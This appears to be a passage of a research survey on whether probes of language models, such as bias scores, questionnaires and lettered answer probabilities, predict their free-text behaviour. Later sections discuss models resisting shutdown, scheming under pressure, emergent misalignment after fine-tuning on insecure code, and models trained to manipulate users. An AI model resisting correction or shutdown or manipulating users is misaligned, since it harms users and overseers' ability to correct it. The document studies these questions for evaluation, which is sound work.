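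The verdicts are not independent of the adjectives. If text in African American English generally makes unfavourable words more probable, the probability of "convicted" would rise along with that of "lazy", whether or not a model would convict anyone when asked to weigh a case. The verdicts do add evidence that the effect extends to other labels and prompts. The overall rates mean little, because a model that convicts 62 percent of people on the basis of a tweet probably had no option to answer that a tweet proves nothing. The 6.6-point difference between the dialects is more informative, because both were tested without that option.

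In the job results, the average score across all 84 occupations was slightly negative, and Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models are less likely to associate speakers of African American English with any job. This reading could mislead, because the listed occupations would also lose probability if the models moved some of it to words that are not occupations. Such a change in candidate mass has no clear bearing on whether someone gets hired. The ranking of the occupations by prestige is less open to this objection.

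A researcher could check the scores independently by having the model screen job applications in realistic conditions. The researcher would write each cover letter in both dialects, have the model produce its usual assessment, and count the invitations to interview for each dialect. If the adjective associations predict behaviour, models with stronger associations should show larger gaps between the dialects. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that the details of their tasks are constructed, but their method would come very close to measuring a real screening tool if a company built one that compared the probabilities of "hire" and "reject".

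The study also found that two tests of the same model can give different results. When the prompt named African Americans openly, GPT-4's leading adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". In this open test, the average favourability of the adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2, rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. In the dialect test, it stayed about the same (−1.15 and −1.03). Hofmann and colleagues interpret this as training that hides racism without removing it. A more cautious reading is that the models react differently to the name of a group and to its dialect. The dialect test is the better guide for an employer whose applicants never state their race but write in their own dialect.

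### Image search with CLIP

The highest correlations between a bias score and behaviour come from CLIP and a related model, BLIP-2. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) compared the models' associations with the results of searches, without fine-tuning the models. One experiment used 1,000 images of Black women's faces, made by blending photographs from the Chicago Face Database. It also used about 20,000 English words that people had rated as pleasant or unpleasant, each placed in a sentence such as "This is the word happy".

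The association score for an image *w* compares its similarity to the 25 most pleasant words (*A*) and the 25 most unpleasant ones (*B*):

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{\text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)}{\text{std}_{x \in A \cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

For each of the 1,000 images, the model retrieved the 500 words that fitted best, and Ghate and colleagues averaged the words' pleasantness ratings. They then computed the rank correlation between these averages and the images' bias scores. In other experiments, they used words to search for images, or measured which social group the results belonged to. The average correlation over 114 such analyses was 0.83.

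Of these, 42 were baselines that any competent model should pass, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The baselines do not inflate the result. The four kinds of bias analysis averaged 0.81, 0.78, 0.91 and 0.78, or 0.82 overall.

Much of this agreement arises because both figures are calculated from the same similarities. The model computes each image's similarity to each of 20,000 words. The association score summarises 50 of these similarities, and the search picks out the 500 highest, which can include any of those 50. If an image's vector is closer to pleasant words in general, both figures go up.

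Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship is not trivial, because it varies between groups and models. With BLIP-2, for instance, the correlation was only 0.51 for Asian men in one experiment and 0.86 for White women. This is a fair point, since fifty extreme words need not represent the other 19,950, and it is useful to know that they usually do so fairly well. But the finding is closer to showing that a short test can replace a long one than to predicting new behaviour.

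The correlation in the example is across images of Black women, so it shows which of these images retrieve more unpleasant words than others. It doesn't directly show that a gap between Black women and White men in the association score reappears at the same size in the search results. A higher correlation also doesn't mean more bias. Ghate and colleagues found higher correlations in the larger of two CLIP models and warn that bias spreads more as models grow. But the larger model also did better in the baseline with pleasant and unpleasant pictures (0.88 against 0.80), so its similarities may simply be more consistent.

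For someone who runs an image search on unmodified CLIP, the bias score should closely reflect the search results, because the search ranks pictures by the same similarities that the score summarises. The results can also be examined directly, without a separate score. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports searches for 374 words in FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race and gender. CLIP retrieved mostly Middle Eastern men for "terrorist", and a version trained on open data associated "homemaker" especially with Indian women. This method measures search behaviour directly, but only for that collection. In a collection with few Middle Eastern men, a search for "terrorist" would have to return other people's faces as well.

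A search of this kind also ranks many pictures for a single phrase, so the result doesn't depend on which other labels are on the list, as it did with CLIP's crime labels. Raw similarity is the right measure for predicting search results, because a picture that matches nearly every caption slightly better than other pictures do really will come up more often.

### Image-text models after fine-tuning

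The close match seems to depend on using the model unchanged. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models for particular tasks. According to Ghate and colleagues' summary, bias before fine-tuning did not consistently correlate with bias in the tasks. Kaneko and colleagues found something similar for language models, and the explanation may be the same, since the task's data can add or weaken associations.

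The contrast between the two image studies does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, though. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) note in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* that Cabello and colleagues used models based on LXMERT, which has a different design from CLIP. The bias measures and tasks also differed. A better experiment would take one CLIP model, measure its associations, and run the same searches before and after fine-tuning.

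"Performance" in the title of that last paper means accuracy on 35 image tasks, not bias in them, so the paper does not supply the missing evidence linking association scores to biased behaviour. Across 131 CLIP models, accuracy correlated with how much more strongly a model associated flowers than insects with pleasant things (0.56), and musical instruments than weapons (0.78). An association score can be higher because a model has learned ordinary associations well, so a gap between two models in a test of social groups may partly reflect their general quality.

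### Closeness to the task

These studies suggest that a bias score predicts behaviour best when the task computes nearly the same quantity from similar inputs. Image search with unmodified CLIP almost fully meets this condition, whereas writing a bedtime story is very different from predicting the word after "accountant is". The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive because it comes from comparing studies that used different models and statistics. Only Orgad and Belinkov varied one aspect of the similarity, the texts, while holding the rest constant.

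A general-purpose bias score, measured once and quoted for every use of a model, therefore has the weakest support. It is better to start with the number or text that the finished program acts on. If an employer's tool compares the probabilities of "interview" and "reject", the researcher can measure those two probabilities on real applications, changing only the names or the dialect. If the tool writes a paragraph about each applicant and a manager decides, no short list of labels is a close substitute, so the researcher will have to collect the paragraphs and see what the manager does with them.

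## Value, personality and safety scores compared with free responses

A bias score for a tool that screens job applicants can be checked against the tool's decisions. Scores for a model's politics, personality or attitude to shutdown usually have no comparable decision to predict. These traits matter because of what the model writes when someone asks it for advice or help with a task, so its free responses are the natural criterion. Free responses are harder to measure than a hiring decision, and several of the best-known studies restrict them in some way.

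### A political quiz without the options

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and places the respondent on an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (libertarian to authoritarian). In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 papers that had given the quiz to language models. Ten of them used prompts that pushed the model to pick one of the four answers.

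Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the quiz with its options but did not instruct them to choose one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, picked an option for 75.8 percent of the propositions, while three of the four GPT models never did. Of 100 replies that did not pick an option, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 were refusals. These models usually discussed the proposition, and a forced answer shows what they do when the prompt rules that out.

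The next experiment also removed the options and had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write about each proposition, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice version to mostly disagreeing in its writing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model went from disagreement to agreement on any.

Röttger and colleagues describe the models as more right-leaning and libertarian in open text. But if every reversal goes from agreement to disagreement, its political direction depends on how the proposition is worded. A model that stops agreeing with a left-wing statement moves to the right, whatever the reason. About a third of the changes on the economic scale went left, as one would expect if the models had stopped agreeing with both left-wing and right-wing statements. A tendency to agree when choosing from a list, or to disagree when writing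 an essay, could therefore explain much of the apparent change in politics. Including propositions worded the opposite way would help separate this tendency from a political shift.

The models' opinions were also inconsistent in open text. Across ten writing tasks, GPT-3.5 took opposite sides on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10, compared with 23 and 14 across ten wordings of the multiple-choice question. The writing prompts also demanded a clear stance, so the models could not give their usual two-sided reply without disobeying instructions. Röttger and colleagues recommend making claims about how a model behaves in a particular use rather than about its values in general.

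These models are now old, but *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the forced-choice quiz, with the caveat that a fixed set of answers does not capture open-ended reasoning.

### More consistency in larger models

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, 2024) compared free-text answers with label probabilities. They used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, some controversial (euthanasia) and some not (Thanksgiving). They measured multiple-choice answers by the probabilities of the option letters and used Llama 3 to judge which side each free-text answer took. They conclude that models with at least 34 billion parameters are relatively consistent across the two formats, as well as across paraphrases and related questions.

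The inconsistency measure is 0 when a model gives the same distribution of answers every time, and about 0.46 when it switches completely between two answers. Across related questions on one topic, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and people averaged 0.29. This comparison is biased in the model's favour, because people gave one answer per question while the model's score came from probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent on one question and 40 percent on the next, its preferred answer has changed but its inconsistency score is small. A person who makes the same change from "yes" to "no" scores about 0.46, the maximum for two answers.

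The same feature may help explain why the base version of Llama 3, with an average of 0.12, looked even more consistent. A model that splits its probability evenly on every question is perfectly consistent by this measure, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models answered census questions with a nearly even split once option order was balanced.

Most of the chat models were somewhat less consistent across related questions in free text than in multiple choice. Yi was 27 percent more consistent in multiple choice, and a Japanese model built on Llama 2 was 57 percent more consistent, although Llama 2 itself was 20 percent less consistent. Multiple-choice questions can therefore make a model's opinions look more settled than they are in its free-text answers.

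The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Moore and colleagues used larger models and included many uncontroversial questions, on which models are more consistent. Llama 3's inconsistency was close to 0 on women's rights but about 0.4, nearly the maximum, on euthanasia. A score from one question is therefore a reasonable guide on women's rights but a poor one on euthanasia.

### Questionnaires and replies to real queries

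Song and colleagues compared questionnaires with a measure closer to everyday use. They gave eight open models two questionnaires about values, with 40 and 21 items, and two about personality, with 44 and 10. The everyday measure was based on Value Portrait, a collection of 104 queries that people had sent to chatbots, Reddit or the advice column Dear Abby. Each query has five ready-made replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how close the replies were to their own thinking and had filled in the 21-item and 10-item questionnaires. A reply counts as expressing a value or trait if people's ratings of it correlate at 0.30 or more with their questionnaire scores for that value or trait.

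The model never sees the five replies as options. The program scores each one as a continuation of the query. To score a value or trait *c*, it takes the *n* queries that have at least one reply expressing *c* and computes

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\bar{L}_1 + \bar{L}_2 + \dots + \bar{L}_n}{n}$$

Here $\bar{L}_1$ is the average log sequence probability of the replies to the first query that express *c*, and so on for the other queries. The model's profile is the ranking of the ten values or five traits by this score. The table shows the average rank correlations between profiles, first with summed log probabilities and then with a correction for length.

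| Profiles compared | Summed | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Two value questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Two personality questionnaires | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Replies and the 40-item value questionnaire | 0.31 | −0.04 |
| Replies and the 21-item value questionnaire | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Replies and the 44-item personality questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Replies and the 10-item personality questionnaire | 0.11 | 0.14 |

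On average, the questionnaires agree with each other much better than with the replies, but the correlations vary widely between models. The correlation between the 40-item value questionnaire and the summed scores was 0.72 in Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 in the smaller Qwen 3 model. The personality correlations use only five traits, so they are very noisy for any one model.

The questionnaires may agree partly because models can tell what the items measure. Song and colleagues asked the models whether each item measured a given value or trait. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.69 to 0.83 for the questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies. The researchers then rewrote the questionnaire items to be less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of how such a person behaves. After the change, the trait behind an item explained 24 percent of the variation in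 the models' personality answers, down from 49 percent. For values, the drop was smaller and less certain, from 53 to 43 percent.

A model may give matching answers to ten items about kindness because it recognises their topic. The topic of the lettered question about shutdown is at least as easy to recognise, and a model trained to be agreeable could favour "accept" for the same reason.

Questionnaire answers and replies also differed when the models role-played. When the models took on a persona, such as a young person or a conservative, their questionnaire answers mostly shifted in the same direction as real differences between groups of Europeans. The average cosine similarity between the models' shifts and the human differences was 0.60 for the longer value questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies.

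### Do the fixed replies stand for free ones?

These results show that questionnaires poorly predict the probabilities of 520 fixed replies. Whether questionnaires also poorly predict what the models would write depends on how well the fixed replies represent the models' own replies.

Song and colleagues checked this by sampling ten replies to each query from each model and ranking them by probability together with the five fixed ones. The median rank of the best fixed reply was 1 in four models and between 9 and 11 in the other four. Eleventh is the lowest rank the best of five replies can get, and means that all ten sampled replies were more probable. For the two Gemma models, this happened on at least half of the queries. The overall median rank was 4, which seems acceptable compared with the 2 expected if the fixed replies were no different from the model's own, but it combines these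 two very different groups.

A median rank of 1 means that a fixed reply was usually more probable than anything the model wrote in ten attempts. This doesn't show that the model would usually write that reply, because sequence probability favours short texts. A short fixed reply can rank first even if the model nearly always writes at length.

In the larger Qwen 3 model, replies that express benevolence had an average log probability of −124, which corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴. A probability this low is not a fault in itself, because any particular wording of a long reply is extremely improbable, including the one the model goes on to write. But the profile describes the model's behaviour only if the probability of a fixed reply rises and falls with the total probability of all replies that express the same value. Holtzman and colleagues' example of "USA" and "U.S. of A."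 shows that a single wording can represent even a simple idea badly.

Length also affects how the values rank. After the length correction, agreement with the 40-item questionnaire fell from 0.31 to −0.04. Song and colleagues rightly point out that the questionnaires agree better with each other under both scoring rules. But the two rules produce noticeably different value profiles for the same models, and it is unclear which profile is better without free replies for comparison.

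The formula also fails to compare a reply with the other four replies to the same query. Each value's score is averaged over its own set of 9 to 45 queries, so a value can rank low because its queries happen to have long or unusual replies. Benevolence ranked first in seven of the eight models, which could reflect a shared disposition or shorter benevolent replies. Subtracting the average log probability of all five replies to a query would remove differences between queries, but not differences in length between replies.

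Some of the labels are probably also due to chance. Of the 5,200 possible pairings of a reply with a value, 286 reached the required correlation of 0.30. About 46 people rated each reply. With a sample that size, roughly 2 percent of pairings, or about 110, would reach 0.30 by chance even if no reply were related to any value. Such errors lower the correlation between the replies and any other measure.

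The labels linking replies to values carry some information. Song and colleagues derived these links from four-fifths of the human raters and tested them on the rest. People's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with, so it is reasonable to expect some agreement in models too. The value behind a reply explained 8.4 percent of the variation in the human ratings, compared with 2.3 percent expected by chance, but no more than chance in the models' probabilities. Unlike those probabilities, people's ratings have no built-in penalty for length, so this check does not rule out length as the reason for the models' result.

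The study is therefore good evidence that a questionnaire does not give a general description of a model, because a second reasonable measure gives a different description. It is weaker evidence about free responses, since it used fixed replies. Song and colleagues chose fixed replies because earlier work had found that labelling values in free text is prone to error.

### Ratings, choices and free answers

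In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave 5,144 situations from four collections, including Value Portrait, to 35 configurations of open models, 15 of them base models. Each model rated every suggested response individually, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote a free-text answer without seeing any suggestions. It also filled in the 40-item value questionnaire.

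Ratings predicted choices fairly well. Only 17 configurations gave enough valid answers for the comparison. In all 17, the higher-rated response won more often than chance in each of the four collections, and 10 of the 17 also met the study's requirements for coverage and statistical significance. In the median configuration, the higher-rated response won about 73 percent of the time, counting tied ratings as half a win.

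The link to free answers was weaker. Chetvergov and colleagues automatically scored each model's ratings, choices and free answers to rank ten values. The table gives the median rank correlation within a model.

| Profiles compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 |

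One situation helps explain the lower figures. GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but when it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. The model's own free response was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

Some of the drop from 0.73 to 0.43 comes from the method. Ratings and choices concern the same suggested responses, so if the scoring program scores the values in a response incorrectly, the error affects both profiles alike. Free answers are new texts, on which the program makes new errors. The 0.04 is harder to attribute to the method, but it comes from only 14 configurations, and the questionnaire differs from the free answers in subject matter as well as format.

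In a further test, the models had to choose between their own earlier answer and each suggested response. The score was 1 if a model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the suggestion in both, and 0 if the order changed its choice. All 17 configurations that met the requirements preferred their own answers, with a median score of 0.79. This suggests that in any probe with a fixed list, a model would usually prefer the answer it would have given on its own to the option it picks from the list. However, the models may have been responding to the familiar style of their own answers rather than the content.

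Statements and conduct can correlate weakly in people as well as in models. Chetvergov and colleagues note that social psychologists have long studied the gap between people's attitudes and their behaviour. A correlation near 1 would therefore be an unreasonable standard. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Kovač and colleagues in which models' stated values correlated below 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 percent of the variation.

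### Errors in scoring free text

Every comparison with free text depends on a person or program that decides what the text means. How well this works depends mostly on how fine the categories are:

| Study | What the scorer had to decide | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Taubenfeld and colleagues | Which of two actions the reply recommends | Matched the researchers' labels in 100 of 100 replies |
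| Röttger and colleagues | Agree, disagree or neither | Matched the researchers' labels in 199 of 200 replies |
| Moore and colleagues | Which side of an issue the answer supports | Median kappa of 0.7 among three models |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Which of ten values the answer expresses | Kappa of about 0.4 among human annotators |

Scorers can reliably tell whether a reply recommends accepting a shutdown. Identifying the values behind the reply is much harder, and the results depend heavily on the scoring method. Chetvergov and colleagues applied five scoring methods to the same answers. One found no value in 47 percent of them, while another found several values in 96 percent. Each of these two matched a third method's choice of leading value in only about one in three answers.

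Random scoring errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. If $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of two measures, meaning how well each correlates with an independent repeat of itself, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

If a probe has a reliability of 0.9, the scores from free text have a reliability of 0.4, and the true correlation between them is 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.42. Random errors are a smaller problem for a model's overall profile than for single answers, because averaging over thousands of answers removes most of them. Averaging does not remove systematic errors. If a program wrongly detects "security" in most texts, security will rank high in every model's profile.

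A comparison also needs an estimate of the highest agreement that could be expected between the two measures. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) illustrates this with models from five families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose a health condition. They also wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those that reflected their most preferred values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier counted as more important.

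The ranking of values from the forced choices correlated only weakly with the ranking from the written arguments. But the rankings from 5 arguments also agreed poorly with those from 10 or 20, even though the dilemmas and models were the same. The choices could not closely match all of these rankings, so the weak correlation is partly due to the instability of the argument rankings and does not show that the choices were wrong. The arguments were also not spontaneous, because the prompt asked for them in order of preference.

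A researcher can find the highest correlation to expect between a probe and free-text scores by having the model answer every question twice in free text and correlating the two sets of scores. By the formula above, this ceiling is the square root of that correlation, even for a perfectly reliable probe. If the two sets correlate at 0.9, the ceiling is 0.95, and a correlation of 0.4 between probe and text is disappointing. The same 0.4 is close to the best possible result if the two sets correlate at 0.2, because the ceiling is then 0.45.

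### Advice on everyday dilemmas

Situational judgement tests describe a realistic problem and ask what to do. Free-text answers are easier to score in these tests because the researcher decides in advance which two actions to look for. Taubenfeld and colleagues used such tests to compare the advice 25 models gave with the same models' questionnaire answers.

Statements from psychological questionnaires were reworded as general advice ("I recommend that a person should..."), and a model wrote dilemmas in which a user could follow the advice or go against it. In one dilemma, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, and the user has not yet checked their savings or work schedule. All the human annotators preferred waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking. For the questionnaire, the tested models rated their agreement with the general advice from 1 to 7.

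All 25 models' self-ratings fell in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most of the models recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas. This comparison used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, because an obviously right answer could hide a model's own tendency.

This striking contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The middle of a seven-point scale need not correspond to half of a given set of dilemmas, especially when the instructions for writing them called for two plausible actions. A set with riskier impulsive options might have produced a share of 30 percent. Comparing rankings avoids this problem. Models that claimed more of a trait often did not show more of it in their advice, and some models gave less supportive advice for the statements they agreed with most than for the others. In a summary for Google's research blog, Taubenfeld and colleagues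 say that settling the debate about self-reports is beyond the scope of their work.

According to *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024), situational judgement tests for people have often had poor construct validity, meaning that it is unclear which trait they measure. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked for this problem by having three people judge whether each dilemma fitted its statement. The raters rejected 8 percent of the dilemmas, but 87 percent of a sample in which the researchers had deliberately mixed up the statements, which shows that they were paying attention.

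The prompt also limited the free replies to two sentences and required the model to recommend exactly one of the two actions. In early trials without these limits, most models often said that both options were possible. Taubenfeld and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that a user can insist on a clear answer, and that a model often has an inclination even when its first reply is neutral. Their results are a good benchmark for conversations in which the user insists. If the user only asks for advice, a two-sided reply may be more typical.

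Even where people were evenly divided on a dilemma, a model's 20 replies to it agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time on average. A model's average across dilemmas can therefore be near one half although its replies to each one barely vary. A label probability for the specific dilemma might predict those replies much better, and the published dilemmas make this easy to test. A researcher could compare an open model's probabilities for the two actions in each dilemma with the share of its replies that recommend each action.

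### Closer to real use

None of these studies recorded what models do for their users. Value Portrait comes closest because its queries are real, but its replies are fixed. Unlike invented scenarios, records of real conversations would show how often a situation comes up and how users phrase it. A model's tendency to recommend impulsive purchases matters more if thousands of people ask it about purchases every day.

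Such records are less suited to comparing models, because people may use different models for different things. Replaying the same opening messages to several models solves this for the first reply, but the user's later messages may not fit the new replies.

Developers can run controlled tests with longer answers. When Anthropic tested the written specifications for how its models should behave, models from four companies, including Anthropic, responded very differently to many scenarios. In the Google study, ten models from different families mostly recommended the same action, with an average agreement of at least 83 percent even where people were divided. The difference in scenarios may fully explain this contrast. But reducing each reply to one of two actions also hides differences, since two models can both advise a user to confront a colleague while only one warns about the consequences.

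For safety, the most relevant criterion is behaviour under pressure. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 24 models on 904 scenarios in six categories, including honesty, scheming and corrigibility, which is a model's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The scenarios, which human raters judged realistic, give the model conflicting instructions and simulated tools, and some increase the pressure over several turns. A lettered question about shutdown has none of these features, so a model could give "accept" a probability of 99 percent and still resist shutdown after a user argues for five turns that it would ruin an important project.

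Anyone with access to the models' probabilities could test this by comparing each model's probability of "accept" on the shutdown question with its corrigibility score. The study's factor analysis would complicate the interpretation, because it found that alignment behaves like a single general quality, much as general intelligence does in people. A model that does well in one category tends to do well in the others, so the probability of "accept" could correlate with corrigibility only because both reflect how thorough the model's safety training was. The probability would have to predict corrigibility better than it predicts honesty to show that the question measures willingness to accept shutdown in particular.

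## Tests on models whose disposition is known

Finished models differ in many ways at once, so a correlation across them can rarely show what a probe measures. A researcher can avoid this problem by training the disposition into a model herself. For example, she makes two copies of one model, trains the first to resist shutdown and the second on unrelated material, and confirms from their behaviour that only the first resists. The probe should then detect the tendency only in the first copy.

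This design also solves a problem that neutral contexts could not. As before, *w* stands for word frequency, *d* for the disposition and *c* for the scenario. Both copies see the same prompt, so

$$L_{\text{trained}} - L_{\text{control}} = (w + d_1 + c) - (w + d_0 + c) = d_1 - d_0$$

The subtraction removes the effect of word frequency and leaves the change in disposition. It fails if the training changes *w*, for example by training the model to write the same letters that the probe scores.

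Researchers can also install a tendency by instruction, or by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs.

### Training without a description

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky lotteries, without naming or describing the behaviour in the examples. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the models answered "risk-seeking" when asked about their predisposition in choosing between lotteries. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code could state that the code they write is insecure.

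Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. Many of their questions were close to a label probability probe. For example, they asked models to answer "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" in one word. After they retrained a very small part of each model, 100 percent of answers named the trained tendency in models trained to make risky choices, and 85 percent did in models trained to write insecure code. A third group of models had learned to manoeuvre users into saying a secret word. Their answers revealed the word in 66 percent of cases when it was "ring" and 56 percent when it was "spring".

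The tables do not include results for the same models before training, so the size of the shift is unknown. Some questions also made the expected answer easier to guess. In one, the model was told that it had been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way with lotteries and was asked which way, and "risky" is a reasonable guess even for a model with no such tendency.

Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single steering vector could reproduce the effect of the training, so applying the vector for one tendency and testing for the other provides a partial control. With the insecure-code vector, 76 to 87 percent of answers about code reported the fault. With the risky-choice vector, only 18 to 22 percent did. Conversely, the insecure-code vector produced "risk" answers in 10 or 11 percent of cases. The labels therefore respond mainly to the matching tendency, but without a baseline we can't tell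 whether the 10 to 22 percent rates for mismatched vectors reflect false alarms caused by those vectors.

A single vector could succeed for more than one reason. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a similar result as a sign that models draw partly on introspection. A simpler possibility is that the vector makes the idea of risk more prominent everywhere, including in both lottery choices and self-descriptions. The probe would work on these models in either case. But an untreated model's risk-taking may come from many separate habits, with no single direction that also promotes the word "risk". Its risk-taking could then leave the label unchanged.

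### Models made harmful and trained back

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) include the missing baseline in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Both kinds of training are known to make models harmful well beyond trivia and code. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the harmful behavior.

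At each stage, the models chose between two answers, such as "Avoiding or reducing harm as much as possible" and "Accepting or increasing harm if it serves your goals", whose order alternated. The models also replied to 320 provocative prompts, and GPT-4.1 rated how harmful the replies were. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Models | Harmful option chosen | Harmfulness of written replies |
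|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Wrong trivia | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Insecure code | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The forced choice clearly detects the first kind of training and does not flag the untreated models. Across all 15 models, its rank correlation with the harmfulness of written replies was 0.90. In the third row, the choices are almost back to normal but the replies are not, so a developer who relied on the forced choice would wrongly conclude that the repair had nearly worked.

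The gap between 0.09 and 0.43 is partly due to scoring, because Vaugrante and colleagues kept only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt. If a model writes a harmful reply 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one in ten is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

so a low average rate can produce a high score. That does not explain the order of the rows, since the scoring was the same for all of them. The repaired trivia models wrote replies at least as harmful as those of the insecure-code models, yet chose the harmful option half as often. Most of the residual harm was in the two smaller models. The full-size trivia model fell to 0.18 after the repair.

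The answers were also unspecific. After the trivia training, the largest model described itself as unhelpful, harmful, dishonest and evil, among other things. A developer could have learned from these answers that something was wrong with the model, which is useful, but not which behaviour to look for.

### Assigned personalities

Instructions can easily give one model many different dispositions. Okada and colleagues, whose matched pairs of personality statements were discussed earlier, invented 50 people with known levels of five traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. Each prompt described one person with adjectives and words like "very" or "a bit". Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then answered as that person.

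Okada and colleagues compared two formats using the same 60 statements. Models either rated each statement from 1 to 7 or saw the statements in 30 pairs and indicated on a seven-point scale which one fitted better. The statements in each pair belonged to different traits and were almost equally flattering, differing by at most 0.18 on a nine-point desirability scale. The models answered once honestly and once under instructions to make a really good impression.

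With single ratings, the second instruction moved all five traits in the flattering direction in every model. With matched pairs, the shift was much smaller, though it remained in some models. The estimates from matched pairs fit the assigned traits somewhat less closely, perhaps partly because the pairs yield only half as many answers. For most models, the correlation between assigned and estimated traits was still at least 0.5, which Okada and colleagues count as acceptable.

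The number of answers may also have flattered the pairs. Okada and colleagues measured the shift as

$$d_z = \frac{\text{mean shift across personas}}{\text{standard deviation of the shifts}}$$

Fewer answers make each estimate noisier, which raises the standard deviation in the denominator of *d*. If the mean shift is 0.5 and the standard deviation grows from 0.5 to 1, *d* falls from 1 to 0.5 although the models have exaggerated just as much. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the average profiles of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also moved less with pairs.

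It is hard to show that one format measures traits better than another when the models haven't been assigned known traits. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* that forced choices separated six ordinary models better than ratings did, but the larger differences are an improvement only if they reflect real differences between the models.

In Okada and colleagues' test, however, the known disposition is described in the prompt, so a model can recover it by reading. The model may not then behave like the person described. In Song and colleagues' study, personas moved questionnaire answers in the human direction but did not do the same for the probabilities of everyday replies. Okada and colleagues also used written ratings, so their result supports the design of the pairs more than the use of token probabilities.

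### One intervention, two formats

Steering lets a researcher compare formats directly, by applying the same change to a model and measuring the effect in each one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used questions with two lettered answers, one showing a behaviour and one its opposite. They recorded the model's activations at the answer letter and averaged the difference between the two answers over hundreds of questions. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting the vector should weaken it.

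They measured the effect on 50 new questions per behaviour, first by the probability of the letter matching the behaviour and then by GPT-4's 0-to-10 rating of a free answer. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with the vector subtracted, absent and added. The paper calls the shutdown row "survival instinct", but high values mean willingness to be switched off.

| Behaviour | Letter probability | Rating of free text |
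|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.15, 0.30, 0.75 | 0.58, 0.26, 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.20, 0.64, 0.91 | 2.30, 2.82, 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.39, 0.81, 0.90 | 2.60, 3.28, 3.84 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.40, 0.75, 0.73 | 0.20, 1.65, 4.38 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.27, 0.34, 0.62 | 4.28, 4.75, 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54, 0.69, 0.62 | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42, 0.74, 0.89 | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 |

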